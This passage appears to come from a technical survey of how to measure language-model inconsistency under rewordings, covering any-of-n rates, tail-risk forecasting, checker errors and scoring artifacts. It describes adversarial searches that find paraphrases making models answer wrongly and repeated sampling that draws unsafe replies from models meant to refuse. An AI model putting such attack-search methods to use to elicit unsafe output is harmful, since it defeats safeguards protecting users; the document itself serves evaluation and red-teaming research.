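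*Where World Models Break* (2026), a study of world models, which predict how an environment will change, shows the same dependence on the threshold as in chess. Random and directed methods each tried 64 inputs from the same pool of 12,016 candidates. The best directed method found an error score of at least 1.60 in 54.7% of its runs, and random search did so in 10.9%, a ratio of five. Averaged over sixteen thresholds from 1.50 to 1.65, the ratio was only 2.2. The highest score found averaged 1.572 for the directed method and 1.512 for random search, a difference of 4%. All three comparisons are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much the search helps.

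The 10.9% is the chance that 64 random tries include a failure of that size, which depends on the number of tries and the candidates in the list. According to the same study, it is not an estimate of how often the model fails in use. Random baselines for language models call for the same caution, because they show what the guidance adds but match a typical rate only if the random questions resemble those the rate is meant to describe.

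Two other experiments are informative but lack a matched comparison. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search over rewordings of 241 exam questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly. As in the legal experiment, the model's internal activity guided the search. The search scored 25,691 rewordings by the pattern of that activity, and nobody looked at the answers until it had finished. Rewordings rated as risky did fail more often, so internal signals can guide a search without any feedback from answers. But the controls were two rewordings per question that the search had rated as low-risk, and comparing against these exaggerates the advantage over random choice. The search found individual failures but no new type of wording that reliably causes errors.

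In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause factual errors. During training, the reward for a paraphrase was zero if a judge model found that its meaning had changed, and higher if it made Qwen2.5-3B answer wrongly. The team then tested the paraphrases on other models. On 5,437 simple factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, one paraphrase produced a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so for 26.0% of the questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the model used in training, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. Both rates in each pair use the same questions, judge and trained paraphraser, so the second is higher because it allows five attempts instead of one, not because the paraphraser had better guidance.

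## How does the searched rate grow with the number of variants tried?

In Yu and colleagues' test, the share of questions that GPT-5 got wrong at least once rose from 9.9% with one paraphrase to 26.0% with five. Fifty paraphrases would raise the share further. The size of the increase depends on whether the wrong answers are spread thinly over many questions or concentrated on a few, which can't be determined from the 9.9% alone.

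### Three models with the same typical rate

Suppose a tester draws variants of question i at random, and the model's answer to each variant clashes with its answer to the original with probability pᵢ. The chance that n variants in a row produce no clash is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Averaging over the questions gives the any-of-n rate:

U(n) = 1 − E[(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

The typical rate T is the average of pᵢ, which equals U(1). Researchers also use the formula for U, under the name pass@k, to measure the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Kelly and colleagues use a family score that instead requires success on every attempt.

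Here are three invented models, all with a typical rate of 5%:

| How the flips are spread | 1 variant | 10 variants | 100 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question flips on 5% of its variants | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% of questions flip on half their variants, the rest never | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% of questions flip on every variant, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. For a given typical rate, U(n) grows fastest when all questions are equally fragile and doesn't grow at all when each question flips either always or never, so

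T ≤ U(n) ≤ 1 − (1 − T)ⁿ.

For GPT-5 with five paraphrases, these limits are 9.9% and 41%, and the measured 26.0% is about halfway between them. If the paraphrases were independent draws, the two measured rates would still allow the share after fifty paraphrases to be anywhere from about 30% to about 92%.

A tester can narrow this down by recording the number of flips on each question. With ten variants per question, the first model would show no flips on about 60% of questions and exactly one on another 32%. The second would show around five flips on 10% of questions, and the third would show ten flips on 5%. The average is half a flip per question for all three, so a report that gives only the average leaves out the information needed to predict the curve.

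#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that each question has a fixed pᵢ and that each variant is an independent draw. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this excludes methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones. The formula therefore applies to variants chosen at random, not to guided search.

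Random variants can also break the assumption if the proposer keeps writing near-copies of the same rewording, because a hundred variants may then give the model only a few real chances to flip. The values of pᵢ depend on who writes the variants and how strictly the checker filters them, so a different proposer can produce a different curve for the same model. They also include resampling noise unless the tester removes it.

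The definition of a flip also matters. Faghih and colleagues count a paraphrase set as inconsistent if it contains at least two different answers. In the third model above, all the paraphrases of a fragile question could get the same answer, one that differs from the answer to the original. A test that left out the original would then detect no inconsistency.

Faghih and colleagues also report a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer over the paraphrases. Using more paraphrases makes this rate more precise but does not steadily raise it. For the first model, the rate would tend to zero, even though a hundred random variants would produce a flip on nearly every question.

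### Questions that rarely flip

A question that flips on one variant in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the typical rate, but after many thousands of tries, questions like it are the only ones left to find. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how they shape the curve. If the density of pᵢ near zero is roughly C·pᵇ⁻¹, then for large n the share of questions without a flip is about

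1 − U(n) ≈ C·Γ(b)·n⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. A small b means that many questions have a pᵢ close to zero, and the remaining share then shrinks slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same kind of power law by a change of variable in the formula for U(n).

In a fourth invented model, pᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 10%. Its typical rate is again 5%, and b is 1. After 100 variants, about 10% of the questions have not flipped, compared with only 0.6% in the first model. After 1,000 variants, about 1% have not flipped. If b were one half, cutting the unflipped share to a tenth would take a hundred times as many variants, instead of ten times as many.

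Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with repeated attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and to get models to break their rules using 159 prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance of never succeeding fell exponentially, as (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ does. The averages across problems or prompts mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose rate rose faster. Every prompt succeeded on it within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very resistant prompts to slow the average.

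Real models with the same rate on one try can also have different rates after many tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 requests that they should refuse. When the models always chose the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave an unsafe reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the models instead chose words at random and gave 10,000 replies to each request, Llama gave at least one unsafe reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

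These figures count unsafe replies to repeated requests, not contradictions between rewordings. The starting rate also isn't quite the average of pᵢ, because the models were not yet choosing at random. Errors by the judge model could also inflate the figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce a rate of 63% through those errors alone, though Olmo's much lower figure suggests that this judge erred less often.

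Angell and colleagues then had another model reword nearly every request 25 times, without trying to make the rewordings better at drawing unsafe replies. To measure very small probabilities, they altered each model's internal activity so that it failed more often, and weighted each reply by how much less likely the unaltered model was to produce it. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of an unsafe reply was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For the same request, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who sampled a few replies to the original wording would have recorded both models as safe on that request.

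#### Predicting the curve from a small sample

A common way to extrapolate the rate is to plot it against the number of tries on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. The points are not independent, because they all come from the same samples, and some are much noisier than others. The straight line also assumes a power law, which holds only when the number of tries is large. If most questions flip easily and a small group hardly ever does, the early part of the curve mostly reflects the easy questions, so extending it predicts too many flips.

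They instead model the spread of pᵢ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain how many successes each question had, and the prediction is then

U(n) = 1 − ∏ (β + j)/(α + β + j), with j running from 0 to n − 1.

They also draw more of their samples from the questions with the fewest successes, because whether pᵢ is 25% or 75% hardly affects the prediction for large n. This method predicted the curve more accurately than the straight line did, when both were compared with a reference of 10,000 attempts per question.

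The formula predicts that the answer to every question will eventually flip, because a beta distribution assigns no probability to a flip rate of exactly zero. But a model might never change its answer to some questions under any admissible rewording, and a small sample cannot distinguish those questions from ones where the answer flips once in a million variants.

### The worst of eleven wordings

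In 2024, Cao and colleagues published an early curve for rewordings, testing models that are now well out of date. They took 100 varied user requests and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, which people checked and corrected. A GPT-4 model compared each reply with a reference reply, and the score is the estimated chance that the tested model's reply was better.

To see how the number of wordings affects the result, they took every possible subset of the eleven wordings and averaged the lowest and highest scores. For Llama-2-70B-chat, part of the curve looks like this:

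| Wordings per request | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 |
| 4 | 15.40 | 45.17 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 |

Each doubling from one to eight wordings cuts the worst score by about the same proportion, 27% to 28%. Cao and colleagues describe the curve as levelling off, and chose ten paraphrases partly for that reason. The drop from each added wording does get smaller, but the eleventh still lowered the worst score by more than half a point, so there is no reason to think that 9.38 is close to the worst score over all possible wordings.

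The curve also measures answer quality, not contradiction. Many of the requests ask for advice or a piece of writing, and a dull story does not contradict a good one. Some of the fall may come from variation between runs, since the lowest of eleven noisy scores would be below average even if the wordings were identical.

#### Whether models share their worst wordings

Cao and colleagues found almost no requests for which all seven of their models did worst on the same wording. The share of such requests was 2% within the Llama family and 13% within the Gemma family. A tester therefore can't count on finding the worst wordings once and reusing them for every model.

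Some of this would be expected by chance. Two models choosing at random among eleven wordings would agree 9% of the time and three models 0.8% of the time, so the family figures are slightly above chance. Seven models choosing at random would almost never agree. The full rankings are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven models' rankings of the wordings had an average agreement of 0.24, compared with 0.14 for random rankings. So the models shared a little of their sensitivity to wording, but most of it was specific to each model. The models in Humanity's First Exam shared many more of their failures, but its prompts differ in content as well as wording.

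Cao and colleagues also tried to predict the worst wording for a given model before seeing its replies. The probability the model assigned to the request's text didn't help, and a predictor trained on the model's internal activity did about as well as chance. When four models were asked to choose between the best and worst wordings, the most accurate one picked the better wording 59% of the time.

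Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, later found a weak correlation (0.36) in Llama-2-13B-chat between how far the worst wording was from the original in the model's internal representation and how much the quality of the reply dropped. A search could use this distance to choose which wordings to try first, but it would still need to test them.

### Attempts to raise the worst score

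Cao and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, the model rewrote each request before answering, which made matters worse and lowered Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score from 9.38 to 1.02. Another, training models to give similar replies to different wordings, changed the worst score by less than two points, raising it for one model and lowering it for two.

The third remedy, voting, had a much larger effect. The model writes a single reply, choosing each word by its average probability over all eleven wordings. This raised the 70B model's worst score to 31.36, slightly above its old average, but lowered its best score from 54.86 to the same 31.36, because every wording in the set now gets the same reply. A user's request would arrive in only one wording, so the system would have to write the other ten itself, and a different starting wording might lead to a different set and a different reply.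 The method also takes several times as much computation, and it lowered the 13B model's average score by nearly seven points.

Fu and Barez tried to build the resistance into the model instead, with a method they call latent adversarial paraphrasing. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the model's parameters fixed, find a change to its internal representation of a request that is as large as possible but hardly reduces the probability of the desired reply. This change stands in for a paraphrase that nobody has written.
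2. With that change held in place, train the model to produce the desired reply.

On Cao and colleagues' requests, the method gave a worst score of 1.99 for Llama-3-8B and 1.59 for Mistral-7B, compared with 1.44 and 0.01 after ordinary training on the same data. For Llama-2-13B, the worst score rose from 0.04 to 4.01, but on only 40 requests. These gains are small and probably within the noise, since a second test of the method with Llama-3-8B gave a worst score of 4.98. That model's best and worst scores were still about 48 points apart in both tests.

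Further training Llama-3-8B on preferences between replies raised its average score from 24.6 to 31.5 but its worst score only from 4.8 to 5.1. An intervention can clearly improve a model's typical performance while barely improving its performance on the worst wordings.

### Forecasting the worst of many variants

If a small test finds no flips, the count doesn't show whether a larger test would find any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how close each query came to failure. The paper forecasts unwanted replies, but its method needs only a probability for each variant, so a tester could use the probability that the model's answer to a rewording conflicts with its original answer.

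1. For each of m test queries, measure the probability p that the model gives the unwanted reply, either from the model's own word probabilities or by sampling many replies.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About i/(m + 1) of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
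5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel family applies, which makes the plot in step 4 straight in the tail.

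Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rewording in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability of giving a wrong answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻³ probability. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of rewordings shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a quarter, so it goes from 4 to 3, then to 2.25 and 1.69. The worst of 10,000 rewordings should give the wrong answer about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. A tester could make this forecast from 1,000 rewordings without seeing any wrong answers.

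#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 unwanted replies. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

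A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time. When forecasting how many queries would exceed a given probability, the straight-line method had an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the bell curve.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their rewordings. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. If they split the rewordings individually, as they seem to have done, nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts. In that case, the test supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests more than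 for new requests. The test also covers only a set about twice as large as the one used to estimate F.

#### When the fit fails

According to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, one source of error in the straight-line forecast is noise, because ten points don't determine a line precisely. With the usual way of estimating how rare each point is, the noise also makes the forecast slightly too high on average. Another is curvature. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast will be too high or too low, and the error grows the further the forecast extends.

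The remaining cause is a rare kind of input that the small test didn't include. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model fail, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. A better fit to the same data can't fix this, because the data may contain no information about the rare kind.

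They found such errors on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, where the risk was that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each unwanted reply from one instruction, so those queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low.

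The same problem would affect forecasts about rewordings. A proposer may write only tidy single sentences, while users also ask the same question with typos, in dialect or at the end of a long story. A forecast fitted to the tidy sentences would apply only to more sentences of that kind. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's replies.

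### What guidance adds, and the need for a budget

A guided search adapts to the replies. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 makes a model change its answer. Random search takes 10,000 attempts on average to find such a rewording. If a guided search can reach one in four steps, and one rewording in ten achieves each step, it takes only about forty attempts. This works only if progress at each step is visible, for example as a rising probability of the wrong answer, and if rewording a promising question tends to produce another promising one.

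A guided search's success is not evidence that the guidance helped. In the invented Suez Canal example, 2% of the rewordings changed the answer, so forty random tries would have found at least one of them about 55% of the time.

When a search is guided towards failures, the share of attempts that fail no longer estimates how common failures are. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find cases too rare to occur in practice. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of failure while still concentrating on failures. The method draws prompts at random from a defined distribution, keeps a fixed share with the worst results, and generates new prompts near those, accepting only ones whose results are at least as bad as the cut-off. It then repeats this with a stricter cut-off. If the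 share is a tenth, and 20% of the prompts reach the target after three cuts, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

One study used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long replies. A formula chose the tokens in each prompt using random numbers, so the estimates don't measure how often users would see such replies. To apply the method to contradictions, a tester would first need to define a distribution over admissible rewordings.

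An ordinary searched rate comes with no such probability, so it means little without a stated budget. A rate of 45% could come from a model that flips on 6% of variants if the search tried 10 random variants, or on 0.06% if it tried 1,000. Stating the budget also requires defining what counts as a try. SECA's success rate for GPT-4o-Mini, for example, was 18% or 28%, depending on whether the model answered each searched wording once or thirty times.

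Which of two models looks more consistent can depend on the number of variants tried per question. Suppose model A flips on 1% of variants for every question, while model B flips on half the variants for a tenth of its questions and never on the rest. With one variant per question, A flips on 1% of questions and B on 5%. With ten, they are almost equal, and with a hundred, A has flipped on 63% and B on 10%. Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal in real models. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with up to about 1,000 sampled replies per request, and to more requests beyond that.

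## How many of the contradictions found by search are real?

The share of contradictions that are real ranges from fewer than one in ten to perhaps three in four, depending on the search. A search can overcount them when the checker wrongly accepts a rewording, when an unlucky set of samples makes a wording look unreliable, or when the scoring method misreads an answer.

### Mistakes by the checker

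Even without a search, some of the violations that tests find are false. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes fixed tests that alter the input of a language task and compare the model's two outputs. Reviewers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of a false violation was a faulty alteration of the input. Terragni's overview of what appears to be the same project gives an average violation rate of 18% over about 560,000 tests. If the reviewed violations are typical, the real rate was closer to 11%.

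Such mistakes do more harm in a search, because changing a question's meaning reliably changes the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker accepts 1,000 rewordings. 980 of them mean the same as the original question, and the model changes its answer on 10 of those. The other 20 mean something else, and the model correctly changes its answer on all of them. The checker is right 98% of the time, but 20 of the 30 contradictions the search reports are spurious.

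More generally, let e be the share of accepted rewordings with a changed meaning, g the chance that the model's answer changes on one of those, and f the chance that it changes on a true paraphrase. The spurious share of the finds is then

eg / [eg + (1 − e)f].

As models become more consistent, f falls, but e and g need not. If the model in the example had changed its answer on only one true paraphrase, 20 of the 21 contradictions found would have been spurious. A checker accurate enough for an older model may therefore be too inaccurate for a newer one.

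Real checkers are also less accurate than the invented one. Liang and colleagues compared SECA's checker with two human annotators. The checker accepted every rewording that the annotators considered equivalent (a recall of 1.0), but it also accepted some that they did not. Its precision, the share of accepted rewordings that were equivalent, was 0.774 according to one annotator and 0.677 according to the other. All the published figures fit a sample of 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31. The first annotator would have rejected 7 of those 31, and the second 10. With so few pairs, the true precision could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

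Roughly a quarter to a third of the paraphrases that SECA accepted may have changed the question. If the same share applied to its successes, the searched rate of 28% for GPT-4o-Mini would fall to 19–22%. The share of changed questions could be higher among the successes, since a changed question is more likely to get a different answer. It could also be lower, because a paraphrase counted as a success only if a judge model found the answer's explanation false or unfaithful, and a correct answer to a changed question would often come with a true explanation.

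Sharma and colleagues tested answers based on supplied documents, using a search called PAIR. Its rewriter was told to preserve the question's meaning, but was also given suggestions to introduce ambiguity and subtle hints. An ambiguous question can have two right answers, so two different replies don't necessarily contradict each other.

Two annotators reviewed 150 examples from the experiments. A success requires two equivalent questions and an unfaithful reply, both as labeled by a judge model. One annotator agreed with 82% of the judge's "equivalent" labels and 75% of its "unfaithful" labels, and the other agreed with 89% and 87%. If the judge's errors on the two labels are independent, about 61% of the successes were real according to the first annotator and 78% according to the second. The adapted SECA's success rate of 16% for GPT-5-chat on financial filings would then fall to between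 10% and 13%.

The two people did not agree with each other any better than they agreed with the judge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. On whether questions were equivalent, κ was 0.63 between the two annotators, and 0.68 and 0.64 between each of them and the judge. A better judge model can't fully solve this, because people themselves differ about when two questions are the same.

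One of the published successes is a hard case. The original question asked for all the subsidiaries of Citizens & Northern Corporation mentioned in a filing, and GPT-5-nano listed five. The reworded question asked what the corporation's subsidiary companies were, according to the filing, and the model listed three. In the quoted passage, those three are the corporation's own subsidiaries and the other two were set up by its bank, so both answers are defensible. In another case, the reworded question asked about companies that compete with Hercules Capital "and belong to the same industry", although the original asked only about competitors.

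### Rewrites that fail human review

This problem predates chatbots. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two searches, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replaced words in a text with supposed synonyms until a classifier changed its label. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. Ratings for the successful changes averaged 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. In one film review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling", so a classifier that labels the new review negative is not clearly wrong.

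Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits on similarity and grammar until people's ratings averaged about 4. On five datasets, its success rate against the classifier BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some of the lost successes were real, because strict similarity limits also exclude some good paraphrases.

TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack because its checking was more lenient. When the same experiments held both to the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. Rates found by search can be used to compare searches, or the consistency of models, only if the checks are equally strict.

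The word-swapping search in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) did much worse. Reviewers found that only 7% of its sampled texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. Nearly all of these texts targeted a classifier already trained against such attacks. Perhaps f is small here, so that few true paraphrases succeed and most of the finds are texts with changed meanings.

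Language models write more fluent rewordings, but these can also change the meaning. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied false claims rewritten to get past a verifier, a model that compares a claim with fixed evidence. One claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, while the evidence gave 2007. Mistral-7B's rewrite changed the year to 2007 and added a rumour about 2005. The verifier no longer rejected the claim, so the usual count would record a success. Cen and colleagues counted a success only if the original false claim was still recoverable from the rewrite.

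GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote 400 false claims using five strategies. Each model wrote one version per strategy without feedback from the verifier, so this was not a search. The table gives some of the success rates, as shares of the claims that the verifier originally rejected correctly. The similarity filter keeps a success only if the original and rewritten claims are similar enough by an automatic comparison.

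| Writer and strategy | Verifier | All successes | After the similarity filter | Original claim preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, omitting details | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, omitting details | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, complex rewriting | BERT | 90.0% | 60.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, complex rewriting | BERT | 57.1% | 55.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.1, adding unsupported details | Gemma-7B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

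The 0.3% in the first row is a single claim out of 375. Omitting details is meant to weaken a claim, so that result is extreme but not very surprising. Complex rewriting is a fairer test. Mistral-7B had far more successes there than GPT-4.1, but fewer than a third as many that preserved the claim, so counting only those reverses the ranking of the two writers. The similarity filter removed almost none of the invalid successes that GPT-4.1 produced by omitting details.

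Cen and colleagues' own check is imperfect too. It splits a claim into subject, relation, object and qualifiers such as dates, then tests whether the rewrite preserves each part. Against human labels on 400 pairs, its precision was 81% and its recall was 94%. Without the splitting step, precision was 60%, because the check accepted too many invalid rewrites.

They also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 successes that had lost the original claim. All 40 repaired versions passed the check, but only 9 still fooled the verifier. In most of the other 31 cases, the change in meaning had probably fooled the verifier.

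### Paraphrases written without the answer

Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can also distort a typical inconsistency rate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports this problem in paraphrases that Llama-3.1-70B wrote for a fixed test. One original question asked for a person's nationality, and the answer was "American", but the paraphrase asked about the person's ethnic background, which could have a different answer.

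The team then gave the writer the correct answer and told it to write only questions with that answer. They compared the two methods on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer to 37.0% of the original questions, 36.4% of the paraphrases written with the answer, and 27.4% of those written without it.

When the paraphrases are written without the answer, rewording appears to lower the model's score by nearly ten percentage points, but most of that drop seems to come from changes in the questions. Writers who saw the answer may also have made their paraphrases easier, although the team found no cases where the answer leaked into the wording. Showing writers the answer requires an answer key, so this method doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer yet.

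### Selection on noise

A search can report a contradiction even if every rewording is a perfect paraphrase and the wording has no effect on the model at all. Suppose a tester tries 30 wordings of a question, the model has a 20% chance of answering each one wrongly, and the tester scores each wording on ten samples. The chance that a particular wording gets at least five wrong answers is 3.3%. The chance that at least one of the 30 does so is

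1 − (1 − 0.033)³⁰ ≈ 63%.

Every wording has a true error rate of 20%, but the highest observed rate among them is about 48% on average. The tester would wrongly conclude that the choice of wording can more than double the error rate.

The remedy is to retest the chosen wording on fresh samples. Its expected error rate is then 20% again, and the chance that at least half of 30 fresh answers are wrong is about one in 4,000. The tester should also resample the original wording, because many searches start only from questions that the model first answered correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky.

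Noise affects some searches more than others. SECA ranks wordings by the model's probabilities, so noise has little influence on its choices. Hou and colleagues' mathematics search is more vulnerable to noise because it stopped at the first wrong answer.

Having the model always choose the most probable next word removes most of the noise, but it can exaggerate small effects. If rewording a two-option question lowers the probability of the right option from 51% to 49%, the answer changes every time.

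Checkers can be noisy too. Suppose a checker has a 10% chance of accepting a rewording that changes the meaning, independently each time. If the proposer submits ten near-copies, the checker will accept at least one of them 65% of the time. Rechecking every contradiction the search finds would catch many of these mistakes.

### Errors in scoring

Two answers can also look contradictory when both are right. In one task in the metamorphic tests, the model names the relation between two things. For David Bowie and "Space Oddity", both "singer" and "author" are acceptable, but an automatic comparison may count them as a violation.

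In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of models' reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three open-ended, with twelve prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer, but kept the questions the same.

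The researchers first scored the answers with common automatic methods. For multiple-choice questions, the scorer compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options and ignored what the model would have written. For questions about stories, it counted the words that the answer shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half credit when the reference was "50 years". The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer matched the reference.

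Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% over the twelve templates under the automatic scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with that scoring and half a point with the judge. (Hua and colleagues give the range with the judge as 17 points, but twelve results with a standard deviation of half a point can differ by at most about 2.5 points, so they may have meant 1.7.) If a search over templates had used the automatic scoring, it could have found the 25% template, and the apparent collapse in accuracy would have been mostly a scoring error.

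The table shows how closely the model rankings from different templates agree, where 1 means the order was always the same. Within each row, both rankings cover the same models. For the last column, human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, automatic scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same mark on all twelve templates |
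|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | No automatic score | 0.81 | 88% |

The judge made little difference on MATH, where the automatic scorer already recognised different ways of writing the same expression. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same results as Gemini when used as the judge. The judge's marks also agreed closely with those of the human annotators (κ = 0.92 over all six benchmarks). The greater stability isn't just a result of newer models being better, since the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B, an older model, also fell from 14 points to 2.

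Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results support this for average accuracy and model rankings, but not for answers to individual questions. Over the six benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same mark on all twelve templates, which they present as evidence of stability. But the other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once, as did 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

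The 27% figure counts questions where the result changed across any of a fixed set of twelve templates. A search might find more changes, and so might rewording the questions themselves. The human marks also miss cases where a model gave two different wrong answers. But the MATH templates used different worked examples, so wording alone may not explain all the changes there.

### How to validate a find

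A tester can check for all of these problems after a search with a procedure like this:

1. Keep searching after the first find until the budget runs out, and save every find. If the search stops at a find that later turns out to be spurious, the question may still have a real violation that the search never reached.
2. Ask reviewers whether the two questions must have the same answer, without showing them the model's replies. Morris and colleagues warn that asking about similarity is too vague, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few important words. Include some accepted rewordings that did not change the answer, to see whether changed meanings are more common among the finds. If the reviewer is a model, use one that played no part in the search.
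3. Ask the target model both questions again, with a number of fresh samples decided in advance.
4. Have a person or a judge model read the answers and decide whether they conflict. Count refusals separately.
5. Report the share of starting questions with at least one find that passed every step, next to the original searched rate.

If the search finds too many apparent contradictions to review, the tester can review a random sample of them. The sample should come from the apparent contradictions rather than from all accepted rewordings, because a checker that is 98% accurate overall may be right about only a third of the apparent contradictions.

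The tester can also do a placebo run, repeating the whole search with a proposer that always returns the original question unchanged. Any contradictions in that run come from noise or scoring, because the wording never changed. The placebo run can't detect rewordings that change the question's meaning, so the tester still needs reviewers for those.

#### Real violations that a strict checker discards

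A stricter checker removes spurious contradictions but also discards real ones. Sharma and colleagues' judge rejected 12% of the pairs that one annotator considered equivalent and 19% of those that the other did. Requiring two such judges to agree would remove more bad paraphrases, but if each independently accepted 80% of the good ones, only 64% would pass both.

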